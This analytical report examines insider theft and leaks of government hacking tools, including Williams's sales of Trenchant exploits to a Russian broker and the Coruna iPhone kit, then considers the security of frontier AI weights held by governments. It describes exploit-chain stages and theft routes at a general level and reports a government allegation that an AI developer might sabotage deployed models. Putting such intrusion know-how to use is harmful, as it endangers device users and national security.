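Trenchant kept its sensitive code on an air-gapped network. Williams copied files from it onto a portable hard drive in Washington and Sydney, according to Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025). He moved them to a personal computer, removed anything that pointed to him or the company, and sent them to the buyer over an encrypted connection. Trenchant's rules for removable media are not publicly known.

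In April 2022 Williams opened an anonymous email account in the name of John Taylor and wrote to Operation Zero, a Russian company that buys exploits and resells them. Prosecutors say he chose it because it paid the most. The court papers call the tools Items 1 to 8 and do not say what they attacked. Three of the prices are known:

| Contract | Tool | Price |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Item 1 | $240,000 |
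| December 2023 | Item 2 | $2 million |
| June 2025 | Item 8 | $500,000 |

Each contract provided an initial payment and more money later if the tool kept working. If a software maker patched the flaw a tool exploited, Williams could earn more by supplying a version that got around the patch. In one case he agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. Because the broker was buying maintenance as well as stolen files, an insider who still had his job was more valuable than one who had left.

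Williams collected about $1.3 million of the more than $4 million in cryptocurrency promised in the eight contracts. He told the court he had been suffering from depression and burnout, and his brother wrote that he had been under financial pressure. Prosecutors replied that Trenchant had paid him more than $2.25 million over the same years, and listed a Porsche, jewellery and more than $700,000 spent on holidays. A background check would probably not have flagged a well-paid former intelligence employee.

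### The inquiry he oversaw

In October 2024, the month Williams became general manager, the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had obtained some of its code. The warning came two and a half years after his first sale. The company opened an internal inquiry and had Williams oversee the investigator.

The inquiry confirmed that a broker outside the United States was selling a component of one of Trenchant's products. It found no breach of the secure network, except that a former employee had improperly connected an air-gapped device to the internet. Trenchant gave these results to the FBI in November.

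In February 2025 the company called a developer to its London office for what he thought was a team-building exercise. Williams told him there, on a video call, that the company suspected him of working for another firm, and suspended him. Trenchant later fired him. Colleagues told him the company believed he had stolen exploits for Google's Chrome browser. He told TechCrunch that he had worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to the Chrome ones.

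Prosecutors say Williams stood by while the company blamed a subordinate, a developer, for a theft Williams had committed himself. He may also have steered suspicion towards the developer, but the court papers do not establish that. The company had put Williams in charge of its inquiry, although he was one of the few people with enough access to have committed the theft.

The FBI ran its own investigation. Williams kept selling. Days before agents first interviewed him on 2 July 2025, he delivered Item 8. He told the agents that the most likely way to get code out undetected was for an insider to copy it from the secure network to a phone or an external drive. They interviewed him again on 6 August, and after about an hour they showed him his contracts and the records of his cryptocurrency payments. He confessed to using the method he had described.

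He also admitted that he sold Operation Zero at least one more tool after recognising his code in the hands of a South Korean broker. By then he knew that the broker was selling the tools widely or that its customers were passing them on.

### The sentence and the $35 million

Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets. On 24 February 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced him to seven years and three months in prison, followed by three years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for nine years. He also had to forfeit a house in Washington, cryptocurrency, watches and jewellery.

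Williams was charged with stealing a company's property, whereas Martin, Pho and Schulte had faced charges under the Espionage Act. His lawyer argued that the exploits were unclassified "commercial products", which Trenchant could have sold to any customer without asking the government. He also said that prosecutors had no evidence that Williams knew the tools would go to a foreign government. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* describes the tools as software that the company meant to sell only to the US government and select allies. Both descriptions could be true if Trenchant limited its customers as a business policy. AliKhan said that stealing from such a company "necessarily implicates national security", and Williams accepted that he had harmed the intelligence agencies of the United States and Australia.

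Prosecutors put the company's loss at $35 million. The figure comes from Williams's estimate to the FBI that Items 1 and 3 alone were worth about that much, so it leaves out the other six tools. He knew the prices but was guessing at sales that might never have happened.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the February judgment included $1.3 million in restitution and left a further claim open. Prosecutors wanted $35 million. The judge had planned a closed hearing for late May so that the company and intelligence officials could discuss the damage freely, but the court cancelled it and ordered Williams to pay $10 million to Trenchant and L3Harris. Zero Day puts his total restitution at $11.3 million. The companies' evidence is sealed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the judge doubted the $35 million figure.

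None of these sums measures the harm the theft did to the governments that used the tools. They may have had to stop operations or replace exploits, as the CIA did after Vault 7, but the statements on that harm are sealed too.

### Sanctions on Operation Zero

On the day of the sentencing, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and five associated people and companies. The sanctions freeze any property they have in the United States. The State Department acted at the same time under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a law against the theft of trade secrets. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, notes that the government had never enforced the law before.

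The Treasury did not name the buyer, but said that Operation Zero had sold the stolen tools "to at least one unauthorized user", according to MeriTalk. The Treasury also accused Zelenyuk of seeking foreign intelligence agencies as customers. Operation Zero says it sells only to customers from countries outside NATO. It has offered up to $20 million for tools that break into iPhones and Android phones, according to The Hacker News' *Defense Contractor Employee Jailed for Selling 8 Zero-Days to Russian Broker* (2026).

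The sanctions cannot recover the eight tools, and they will probably do little to a business in Russia that already expected them. Zelenyuk had set up a company in the United Arab Emirates, probably to get around earlier restrictions on Russian bank accounts. The sanctions may matter more to researchers and resellers in other countries, who now risk trouble with American banks if they deal with him.

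### Custody by a supplier

Exploit developers had sold to buyers outside NATO before, but Zero Day writes that they were generally independent researchers selling their own work, often to countries friendly with the United States, such as Israel. Williams was an executive who sold his employer's tools. He was not the first insider suspected of stealing from a company in this trade. John Scott-Railton, who studies hacking firms at the research group Citizen Lab, pointed to a 2018 case in which a former employee of the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group allegedly stole its source code and tried to sell it, and he called for Congress to oversee the industry more closely, Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

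An agency that buys a hacking tool depends on the seller's security for as long as the seller has a copy. The agency can write security requirements into the contract and inspect the seller's network, but it does not choose the administrators or read the logs each day. The seller also has a reason to play down the loss of a tool, since customers may stop trusting it. Another commentator in the Insurance Journal article asked whether governments could still rely on Trenchant's tools, and whether the thefts could expose which government had bought an exploit and how much it paid.

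Trenchant reported its findings to the FBI, and the court papers contain no accusation that the company hid the theft. The public knows much less about Trenchant's failings than about those of the agencies, because the company's inquiry was internal, while parts of the NSA audits and the CIA task force's report are public.

Suppliers also complicate the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which covers only flaws that an agency has learned of. A company can keep an exploit on its own servers before any agency has bought it, so the reviewers may have nothing to consider. If someone steals the exploit during that time, the public is at risk from a flaw that no official decided to keep secret.

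### Coruna

On 3 March 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) described a kit of 23 iPhone exploits. They formed five complete chains, which together covered every version of iOS from 13.0 (September 2019) to 17.2.1 (December 2023). Opening a web page that carried the kit was enough to compromise a vulnerable phone.

Apple has built several defences into the iPhone, and an attacker has to get past all of them to control it. Coruna had exploits for each stage:

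| Stage | What the exploit does | Number in the kit |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Lets a web page read and change the browser's memory | 5 |
| Pointer authentication | Gets past a check that a program's memory addresses are genuine | 5 |
| Sandbox | Breaks out of the restricted area where web pages run | 2 |
| Kernel | Gains control of the kernel, or finds information needed for this | 6 |
| Page protection | Defeats a barrier around memory that even the kernel may not change freely | 5 |

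The kit checked the phone's model and iOS version, then loaded the matching exploits. It stopped if the owner was browsing privately or had switched on Lockdown Mode, Apple's setting for people at high risk of attack.

Such a chain fails if any one of its exploits doesn't work. Some of the later exploits still worked on iOS 17.4, but the browser exploits worked only up to 17.2.1. Apple fixed the newest browser flaw in January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw the kit. By 2025, Coruna was dangerous mainly to people who had not updated their phones, much as EternalBlue had been to owners of unpatched Windows machines.

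Google saw three users in turn during 2025:

| When | User | How they used it |
|---|---|---|
| February | A customer of a surveillance company that Google did not name | Attacks on carefully chosen targets |
| Summer | UNC6353, which Google suspects is a Russian espionage group | Hidden code on many hacked Ukrainian websites, which attacked selected iPhone users from one area |
| End of the year | UNC6691, criminals operating from China | Fake Chinese websites, mostly about finance, which attacked any vulnerable iPhone |

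Google and Ukraine's national cybersecurity team cleaned up the Ukrainian sites. On the Chinese ones, the criminals had added an implant to find money. It searched notes for phrases such as "backup phrase" and "bank account", read QR codes in stored images, and had modules for 18 cryptocurrency apps. Its log messages were in Chinese, and Google thought a language model might have written some of them, while the comments in the exploits were in native English. The criminals could apparently attach their own program to the exploits without understanding them well.

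#### How many phones

iVerify, a mobile security company that analysed the kit independently, estimated that the criminals' version had infected roughly 42,000 devices. Briefly's *A Possible US Government iPhone-Hacking Toolkit*, an extract from a WIRED article, explains the method. A partner company with access to network traffic counted connections to a server that controlled the infected phones, and iVerify inferred the number of phones from the volume.

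The estimate could be too high or too low. A phone that connects from several networks may look like several phones. But Google listed 27 web domains for controlling the implant, and an estimate based on one server could miss phones that used others. The estimate also leaves out everyone attacked by the surveillance company's customer or the suspected Russian group. iVerify sells software that detects Coruna, so it benefits from a high estimate, though it did publish its method.

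WannaCry reached far more machines, but 42,000 devices is a lot for an iPhone exploit chain, since governments usually use such chains against only a few targets. On 18 March Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on DarkSword, another iPhone exploit chain that several groups of attackers had adopted.

### Who built it

Google did not name Coruna's developers. The English comments suggest they came from an English-speaking country, but developers elsewhere often write comments in English.

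Rocky Cole of iVerify told WIRED that the kit had probably cost millions of dollars and resembled code that researchers had publicly attributed to the US government, according to Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026). He called it the first example his company had seen of such tools reaching both America's adversaries and criminals. That claim makes sense only for phones or for what iVerify itself had studied, because EternalBlue had already reached both in 2017, when the suspected North Korean makers of WannaCry used it to demand ransoms.

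TechCrunch's sources had more direct knowledge, as both had worked for L3Harris and knew its iPhone tools. One said that Coruna "was definitely an internal name of a component", according to TechNadu's *US Contractor Trenchant Reportedly Linked to Global iPhone Hacking Toolkit Coruna*. The other found many of the technical details in Google's report very familiar, according to Bug.hr's *Ruski špijuni koristili alate američkog L3Harrisa za hakiranje iPhonea*, a Croatian summary of TechCrunch's article. Both said that Trenchant had developed at least part of the kit.

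This is the best public evidence of who built Coruna. Google learned the name from a test version that the criminals had put online by mistake, and the name is unusual enough for a match to count as evidence. But TechCrunch's sources were anonymous and spoke after Google had published the name, so outsiders can't confirm the match. "At least in part" also allows for other authors, such as a customer or another company that combined Trenchant's component with exploits from elsewhere. Even if Trenchant wrote everything, it may have done the work in Australia, where its founding firms came from, so calling the kit American may be misleading.

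Two of the exploits, Photon and Gallium, used flaws already exploited in Operation Triangulation, a campaign against iPhones that Kaspersky discovered in 2023 on its own office Wi-Fi network. In a later analysis, reposted as SecHub's *Coruna*, Kaspersky calls Coruna the framework used in that campaign. If that is right, somebody was using the kit, or an earlier version, at least two years before it reached the suspected Russian group. The shared flaws alone would not prove this, because other developers could have learned of both flaws from the patches and from reports on the campaign.

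### Whether Williams's sales were the route

Google says it is "unclear" how Coruna passed from one user to the next, though it thinks the spread suggests an active market in second-hand exploits. Pixel Envy's *L3Harris, a U.S. Military Contractor, Likely Built ‘Coruna’ iPhone Hacking Toolkit* notes that TechCrunch did not claim to know the route either. The idea that Coruna passed through Williams is an inference from several facts that fit together.

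The manager's stolen tools may have ended up in the Coruna kit. He stole from the company that probably built at least part of it, and he sold to Operation Zero, a broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer and resold his tools at least once. A suspected Russian group was using the kit by the summer of 2025. The dates also allow for a link, because the kit's exploits covered iOS versions up to December 2023, in the middle of his sales. He signed the $2 million contract that month. Prosecutors noted that the price matched a bounty Operation Zero had advertised in September, when it raised what it would pay for some mobile phone exploits, so Item 2 may have been a phone exploit.

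But nobody has publicly identified any of the eight items as part of Coruna. Trenchant fired a colleague of Williams who was suspected over Chrome exploits, which suggests that at least some of the missing code was unrelated to iPhones. Williams sold eight components and Coruna has 23 exploits, but this mismatch is only weak evidence against a link, since Trenchant sold components both singly and bundled into larger tools, and one item could have contained many exploits.

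The identity of the unnamed surveillance company is a bigger gap. If it was Trenchant, its customer in February 2025 may have been a Five Eyes agency using the kit as intended, and the leak could have happened at any point before the summer. If it was another company, someone must have supplied it with Trenchant's code by February. The supplier could have been Operation Zero, the South Korean broker or an insider whom investigators have not found.

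Someone may also have captured the kit from a target, as Chinese groups probably did when they copied NSA code from attacks. Coruna sent its exploits to the victim's phone through a website, where a defender could record them, and Google recovered parts of the kit that way. The criminals, however, had a test version that still contained the developers' internal names. Operators normally remove such names before an attack, so the kit more likely leaked from someone who had the developers' files. Williams had those files, but so did his colleagues and perhaps some of Trenchant's customers.

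## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Nobody has shown how the Coruna kit reached its later users or how the Shadow Brokers obtained their files. The other six losses are better documented. The table compares all eight, with "unknown" where nobody has published an answer.

| Case | Custodian | Way out | What was lost | Time until somebody noticed | Who noticed | Patch ready? | Who used the material |
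|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow Brokers | NSA | Unknown | Exploits, implants, server records, operators' notes | Unknown; the newest file in the first archive was almost three years old | The group announced it; the NSA may have known earlier | Cisco: no. Windows: mostly, by a month or more | North Korean and Russian state hackers, according to US prosecutors; criminals |
| Martin | NSA and other agencies | Carried home | Paper, and devices holding at least 50 terabytes | About 20 years | Kaspersky, reportedly | Unknown | Nobody, as far as officials could show |
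| Pho | NSA | Carried home, where hackers may have reached it | Classified files, reportedly including hacking tools | More than five years | Disputed: the NSA or Israeli intelligence | Unknown | Russian intelligence, according to press reports |
| Buckeye | NSA | Probably capture in use | An implant and probably an exploit | Up to three years from the first known attack | Symantec | No | Buckeye, a Chinese group |
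| Jian | NSA | Capture in use, or theft of a toolkit | One exploit | Over two years until detection, over six until researchers recognised it as the NSA's | Lockheed Martin, then Check Point | No | APT31, a Chinese group |
| Vault 7 | CIA | A developer copied the backups | Notes, manuals, source code | 321 days | WikiLeaks announced it | Partly; Cisco needed two months | No large attack known |
| Williams | Trenchant, a contractor | A manager copied files to a portable drive | Eight tools | Two and a half years from the first sale | The FBI | Unknown | A Russian broker and at least one of its customers |
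| Coruna | Probably Trenchant, at least in part | Unknown | 23 iPhone exploits | Unknown | Google | Yes, for updated phones | A surveillance company's customer, suspected Russian spies, Chinese criminals |

Some of the table's rows may describe the same loss. Coruna could have leaked through Williams, and the Shadow Brokers could have taken their files from Martin's or Pho's collection. If both links are real, the table lists six separate losses, or fewer if APT31 also copied its exploit from an NSA worker's home computer.

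### Administrators and developers

After Snowden, the NSA focused on its privileged users, and the CIA's task force wanted closer scrutiny of administrators and tool developers. Three people in the table had privileged access. Schulte wrote tools and ran servers, Pho was a developer, and Williams could see all the data on his company's secure network. Insiders also took far more than the groups that probably captured tools in use. Schulte copied at least 180 gigabytes, whereas APT31 seems to have had a single NSA exploit.

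Martin fits this pattern less well. As publicly described, his thefts, which included carrying out paper documents, did not require special privileges. He had a plan for an operation in which he had no role, so the failure was that too many ordinary cleared workers could reach it, and stricter rules for administrators would have done little to prevent that.

If the Chinese groups in the Buckeye and Jian cases captured the tools while the NSA was using them, the losses could have happened without any NSA employee breaking a rule. Reducing the number of administrators would not prevent such losses, because it cannot stop a target from recording an attack.

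As far as anyone can tell, trusted insiders have leaked the most material. It is unproven that they also caused most of the harm, because the source of the most harmful leak, the Shadow Brokers', is unknown.

Only Schulte and Williams are known to have handed anything over, a difference that matters for prevention. Pho said he wanted to work at home, and officials never showed that Martin had given his collection to anyone. A developer like Pho might stop if he knew that the agency recorded every copy, or if he had a secure place to work in the evenings. Williams could read his company's logs, so a record would have deterred him only if somebody else had been reviewing it.

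The table probably also overrepresents insiders. American prosecutors can arrest a contractor in Maryland far more easily than a foreign intelligence officer, and a trial produces public documents. Outsiders who broke into a supplier and left quietly would be much less likely to appear in the table.

### Who finds out

The CIA learned of its loss from WikiLeaks, and Trenchant from the FBI. Public information had credited Martin's arrest to tighter oversight at the NSA until Politico reported that Kaspersky's researchers had tipped off the agency (Fortune, 2019). ITPro's *NSA data thief caught by Kaspersky, not US officials* took this to mean that the government's own monitoring had missed him. Politico relied on anonymous sources, but the FBI did cite Martin's Twitter messages to obtain a warrant.

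Security companies revealed the Buckeye, Jian and Coruna cases, and it is unclear what the custodians already knew.

There are two possible exceptions. The first is Pho, whom the NSA may have found in its own sweep, if Ars Technica's account is right. The second is a worker who reportedly admitted leaving tools on a remote computer. The agency then "tuned its sensors" to catch China, Russia or anyone else reusing them, according to a Reuters passage quoted by the digital rights group EFF.

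An agency can't reliably detect a leak by watching for reuse of its tools, because it sees only the networks where it has sensors, and a rival can disguise a tool or use it only on other networks. Both Chinese groups had NSA code by March 2016, and the NSA has never said that it noticed.

No public account of the eight cases describes a custodian's own monitoring catching someone in the act. This supports the claim that custodians usually learn of their losses from others, though an agency that did stop a theft would have little reason to announce it.

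Late discovery also affects everyone who uses the software, because an agency cannot warn anyone about a theft it does not know of, even if it has a responsible policy on disclosing flaws.

### The losses nobody can count

The cases that outsiders can study are a sample selected by how they came to light. The Shadow Brokers and WikiLeaks published what they had, prosecutors charged Martin, Pho, Schulte and Williams, and researchers caught Buckeye's tools, Jian and Coruna in use. The table would not include a loss that nobody published, prosecuted or caught, or the tools that agencies kept safe.

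Any estimate of total losses depends on what share of them becomes public. If half do, eight known losses mean there were sixteen in total. If one in ten does, there were eighty. Nobody outside the agencies can say which share is closer to the truth. The number of tools the agencies hold is also secret, so even a complete count of losses would not give a loss rate.

The share of thefts that are detected probably varies between agencies too. An agency that monitors its networks badly will detect few thefts, so one with no known thefts may be well protected or not protected at all. The CIA's hacking unit had no known thefts until 7 March 2017, when WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7.

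#### The case that agencies mostly keep their secrets

The inspector general of the U.S. intelligence community estimates that its 18 agencies have about 120,000 people, including contractors and military staff. Only a small share of them have access to hacking tools, but over the years that group must still have included thousands of people, three of whom are in the table.

Hacking tools have also stayed secret through years of daily use. The NSA's hacking unit had been running for well over a decade by 2016, and nobody is known to have published a large collection of its tools before then. Its operators reportedly used EternalBlue for more than five years. At the CIA, a thief with administrator access to the backups probably did not get the best-protected folder on DevLAN, which held the finished tools.

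The NSA and the CIA have each had one large publication of their hacking tools. That count is probably close to complete, because mass publication is hard to miss. It is low for organisations that have kept such files for decades, but one of these leaks was enough to make WannaCry possible.

#### The case that there are more losses than anyone knows

The CIA's own investigators judged that the agency might never have noticed a quiet theft by a hostile state, and that this was true of the vast majority of data on its mission systems. Martin took material home for two decades, which suggests that the NSA was not much better at noticing what left on paper.

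Outsiders also recognise captured tools largely by luck. Without the Shadow Brokers' release, Check Point could not have traced Jian to the NSA.

The official record of unauthorised disclosures is probably incomplete as well. Since December 2017, a directive has made the intelligence community's inspector general the central point for reports of these disclosures. Agencies must notify the office within seven business days of opening a preliminary inquiry. In its report for October 2025 to March 2026, the office described a "significant opportunity to strengthen" how agencies carry out the directive, and said it was working towards fuller compliance.

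Even a complete register might miss most of the cases in the table. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) lists no investigations of unauthorised public disclosures opened or completed between April and September 2025. But the law behind that figure covers only disclosures to a journalist or media organisation, so a sale to a broker, a hoard in a garage or an exploit captured abroad would not count. Other bodies, such as the FBI, may also be running their own inquiries.

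The eight cases probably include most of the leaks that were published, but they are more likely to miss thefts by foreign states. A foreign service has every reason to keep a theft secret, and the agencies' own inquiries show that they were poorly equipped to notice one. Eight is therefore best read as a minimum.

### Iran and China

Seven of the eight custodians named in the table are American agencies or an American-owned company, and Coruna probably belongs to that company. But the United States is unusually open about such failures. Its prosecutors file detailed court papers, its inspectors general publish summaries, and a senator released the CIA's inquiry. Two leaks from other countries allow at least a partial check on whether the problem is specifically American.

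In mid-March 2019 an unknown person began offering the tools of APT34, an Iranian hacking group also called OilRig, on hacking forums and Twitter, according to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team. Someone calling themselves Lab Dookhtegan then published material on the messaging service Telegram, including source code, victims' passwords and the identities of operators, according to Dark Reading's *APT34 Toolset, Victim Data Leaked via Telegram* (2019). SecurityWeek reported that somebody had apparently removed the passwords needed to run the tools, and that the leakers said they wanted to destroy the group. Packt Hub, a technology news site, counted six tools. It also reported that ZDNet, another news site, thought its own source might be a foreign intelligence officer in disguise, though the source claimed to have worked on one of the group's campaigns.

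On 16 February 2024 an anonymous user posted internal files of i-Soon, a Chinese security company, on GitHub. The company's customers included China's police ministry, its Ministry of State Security and its army, according to *Hacking firm I-Soon data leak revealed Chinese gov hacking capabilities* (Paganini, 2024). The files contained chat logs, sales material and product manuals, and Unit 42 later judged them genuine with high confidence. A month before the leak, somebody had registered an email address in the company's name, which suggests preparation. Analysts cited in SiliconANGLE's *Data leak reveals inner workings of Chinese state-linked hacking group* (2024) suspected a disgruntled employee. Chinese police opened an investigation, but the culprit was unknown when TechRadar published *Massive leak reveals extent of China’s foreign hacking activities*.

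The i-Soon and APT34 leaks closely resemble the American cases. The i-Soon files, like most of Vault 7, described tools and the people who worked with them. The APT34 leak contained source code, as some of the Shadow Brokers' releases did, but it also exposed individual operators, which the Shadow Brokers mostly avoided. i-Soon was also a supplier, and HarfangLab, a French security company, points out that it was one of many private Chinese firms that hack for hire. A government that spreads its work over such firms, like one that buys from Trenchant, depends on security measures it does not run.

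Every state that hacks risks having its tools captured when it uses them. Lockheed Martin found APT31's Jian on a network, and Symantec analyzed an exploit that Buckeye had used. Both Chinese groups had copied NSA code, and they exposed their own versions by using them.

These cases show that American agencies aren't the only ones that lose their tools, but not whether they lose more than others. The United States may hold more tools and give more people access to them, which would lead to more losses even if its security were equally good. Iran and China may also suffer many losses that never become public, because foreign readers are unlikely to see an Iranian or Chinese equivalent of the CIA task force's report. The Western security companies that study Chinese and Iranian groups may publish fewer findings about their own governments' tools, although Symantec did publish findings on DoublePulsar.

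### Controls since 2017

Most public evidence on whether American agencies have improved comes from their inspectors general, who publish short summaries and keep the details classified. According to Federal Times, the Pentagon's auditors concluded in 2016 that the NSA's measures after the Snowden leaks "did not fully meet the intent of decreasing the risk of insider threats".

The NSA's inspector general then began to publish reports. A Daily Beast article on the first of these in 2018, copied to the Interesting People mailing list, listed three failings: the agency had inaccurate or incomplete security plans for its systems, had not introduced planned multi-person access controls for data centres and equipment rooms, and did not scan removable media for viruses. The inspector general's report for October 2018 to March 2019 named the same three, according to ClearanceJobs (2019), a news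 site for people with security clearances. Defense One (2019) adds that an eight-year-old effort to monitor the authorisation of contractors' hardware and software purchases was still unfinished.

Two-person access is the most relevant of these to theft. Auditors had found it only partly in place in 2016, so the weakness lasted at least two and a half years after they reported it. Scanning thumb drives for viruses protects against hostile software coming in but would not have stopped anyone from carrying files out.

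Other parts of the intelligence system had similar problems. A 2019 audit of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence made nine recommendations on privileged users, six of them significant, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. CyberScoop's *Improve controls on classified information, inspector general tells U.S. intelligence community* explains that the risk extended even to information the office restricts to a trusted few. That August, a Defense Intelligence Agency official said the agency was looking to add a second proof of identity to JWICS, the top-secret network, according to Wyden's letter. This was more than six years after Snowden's leak and almost two years after the CIA's task force reported.

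In the most recent general assessment of the NSA, an outside accounting firm tested the agency's information security from October 2024 to May 2025 under a federal law that requires such reviews. The firm scored the programme below four on a scale of one to five, where four counts as effective. It made 13 findings in five of the six areas it examined, including protecting systems and detecting intrusions, and none in responding to incidents. The NSA Office of the Inspector General attributed the findings to managers who did not consistently carry out and enforce security policies.

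The score covers how the whole agency manages its computer security, and the published summary does not mention the networks that hold hacking tools. A programme can score below four and still have sound controls in many places, and the firm found that the NSA had designed and introduced some controls across the agency and on particular systems. The agency accepted all the inspector general's recommendations, but that doesn't guarantee prompt action. The oldest item on the inspector general's list of unfinished recommendations dates from March 2011, though the list covers every subject the office examines.

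In a classified annex to the intelligence authorisation law for the 2023 fiscal year, Congress directed the intelligence community's inspector general to audit whether agencies comply with insider threat policies. The office listed the reviews as ongoing in its report for the period to March 2025, when it also admitted missing several congressional deadlines for lack of resources. They were still ongoing a year later. The reviews are meant to check whether the agencies' policies meet the common standard and whether the agencies apply them effectively. The second check is needed because of lapses like the shared passwords on DevLAN.

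Reform of staff vetting has also been slow. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had carried out only one of 14 priority recommendations that the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, had identified in May 2025. The recommendations covered staff vetting, among other subjects.

None of this proves that hacking tools are as easy to steal as they were in 2016. Inspectors look for faults, and a network that an agency has fixed may never appear in a public summary. Neither the NSA nor the CIA is publicly known to have suffered another leak on the scale of the Shadow Brokers or Vault 7 since 2017, but this is weaker evidence of better security than it seems, because some thefts may never become public. The agencies have most likely improved unevenly and more slowly than they promised.

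A firmer answer may require better access to records as well as more time. The intelligence community's inspector general has a legal right to any information the office needs, but no technical means of reaching most records held outside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The inspector general's office often has to request them from the agency concerned, and sometimes from the unit it is examining.

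## What the leaks imply for giving states frontier model weights

American agencies have improved the protection of their secrets more slowly than they promised, and they now also have commercial AI models to protect. Some of these models run on government machines, which requires storing a copy of the weights there.

### What governments hold in late 2026

An agency can query a model on the company's servers or keep a copy of the weights on its own network. Secret work usually requires a copy, because an air-gapped network cannot reach the company's servers.

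OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to deploy one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer that Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, shares with two others, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. By 28 August 2025, Venado was on a classified network and running OpenAI's o3, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). The laboratory had earlier described the plan as installing OpenAI's models on the machine. Venado computes on its own chips, so the weights must be in its memory while the model runs. Their security depends heavily on whether OpenAI encrypted them and who holds the keys.

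Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for Congress, that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in 2024 that it was the first to deploy frontier models on classified American networks. Anthropic lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the models' uses. Agencies reached Claude through outside providers, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*.

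A lawsuit between Anthropic and the government revealed more about who controls these copies. In February 2026 the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government argued that Anthropic might sabotage the software. Anthropic told an appeals court that it had no visibility into Claude and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). An Anthropic manager named Ramasamy said in a sworn declaration that Claude ran on an air-gapped system managed by a contractor, according to AIChief. The government's lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic could not alter a deployed model, S&P Global reported.

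A contractor held the weights on the government's behalf. That protects the Pentagon against sabotage, but because the company cannot see its model, only the contractor and the agency could detect someone copying it. In the eight known cases, custodians rarely noticed a theft on their own.

Harris and Cho write that one court permanently blocked one of the government's designations, while another upheld a second designation that lets the Pentagon remove Anthropic's products. Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October. When an agency stops using a model, somebody has to delete every copy, including backups like the ones in which Schulte found the CIA's whole archive.

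The government had already arranged replacements. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection agreed to deploy AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, two of the Pentagon's categories for classified systems. Running a model on such a network requires putting its weights there, whether the company, a cloud provider or the agency operates the servers.

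The Pentagon also wants to train models on secret material. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan to put a copy of a model in an accredited data centre and train it on documents such as surveillance reports. The Pentagon would own the data and would rarely admit company staff. Models can sometimes reproduce their training data, so these weights would contain government secrets. The government would have a good reason not to leave the weights with the company, and a foreign intelligence service would have another reason to steal them.

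Elsewhere the government gets the use of a model, or influence over it, and no weights as far as anyone has announced:

- GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for sensitive but unclassified work, was due to offer ChatGPT from early July 2026, according to Konkel and Kelley (2026), in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*.
- The administration has decided which companies may use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Constantin described in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026). It can do this without holding a copy.
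- Six companies that signed an accord with the White House agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal controls by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The NSA's role is harder to classify. It has a key part in the government's voluntary programme for testing new models, and a senior official said in August that it wanted access to "all" of them (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). "Access" could mean a login or a copy of the weights, and the NSA would be a custodian only if it held a copy. The administration had still not published its framework for frontier models in mid-October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). It was unclear which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing them with other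 governments.

### The argument from the leaks

The losses at the NSA and the CIA suggest an argument against handing over weights:

1. Intelligence agencies lost secrets comparable to weights.
2. Thieves would want frontier weights at least as much as they wanted those secrets.
3. Agencies would guard weights about as well as they guarded their hacking tools.
4. So an agency that receives weights may lose them.

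Like hacking tools, weights are files that a thief can copy, but far fewer people need to open them. CIA developers worked with each other's code, whereas nobody needs to read weights to use a model. An agency can keep the weights in one place and let thousands of employees query the model without giving any of them the file. The know-how behind a model is much harder to confine this way, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues explain in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). The CIA's Gold folder probably escaped the theft, which suggests that central, better-protected storage helps.

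Some people still need direct access to the weights, for example to train the model further or study how it works. Security experts RAND interviewed for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) disagreed sharply over how many people should have it. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought a limit that low was unnecessary or impractical.

A model is also easier to keep secret in use than an exploit. An agency has to send an exploit to its target, which is probably how Buckeye and APT31 got their copies, but it can keep a model in place and send out only answers. This advantage disappears if armed forces put weights on vehicles or weapons that an enemy can capture. RAND also lists distillation, in which an outsider collects enough of a model's answers to train an imitation on them, among the ways to steal a model's abilities.

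Thieves would probably want frontier weights. Williams got a contract worth $2 million for one tool that a single patch could have made worthless. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting the most capable models, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people and budgets of up to $1 billion, and they expect models that can automate AI research to attract such attackers. But weights lose value as better models come out, and a thief has little reason to steal a model if an equally good one is free to download.

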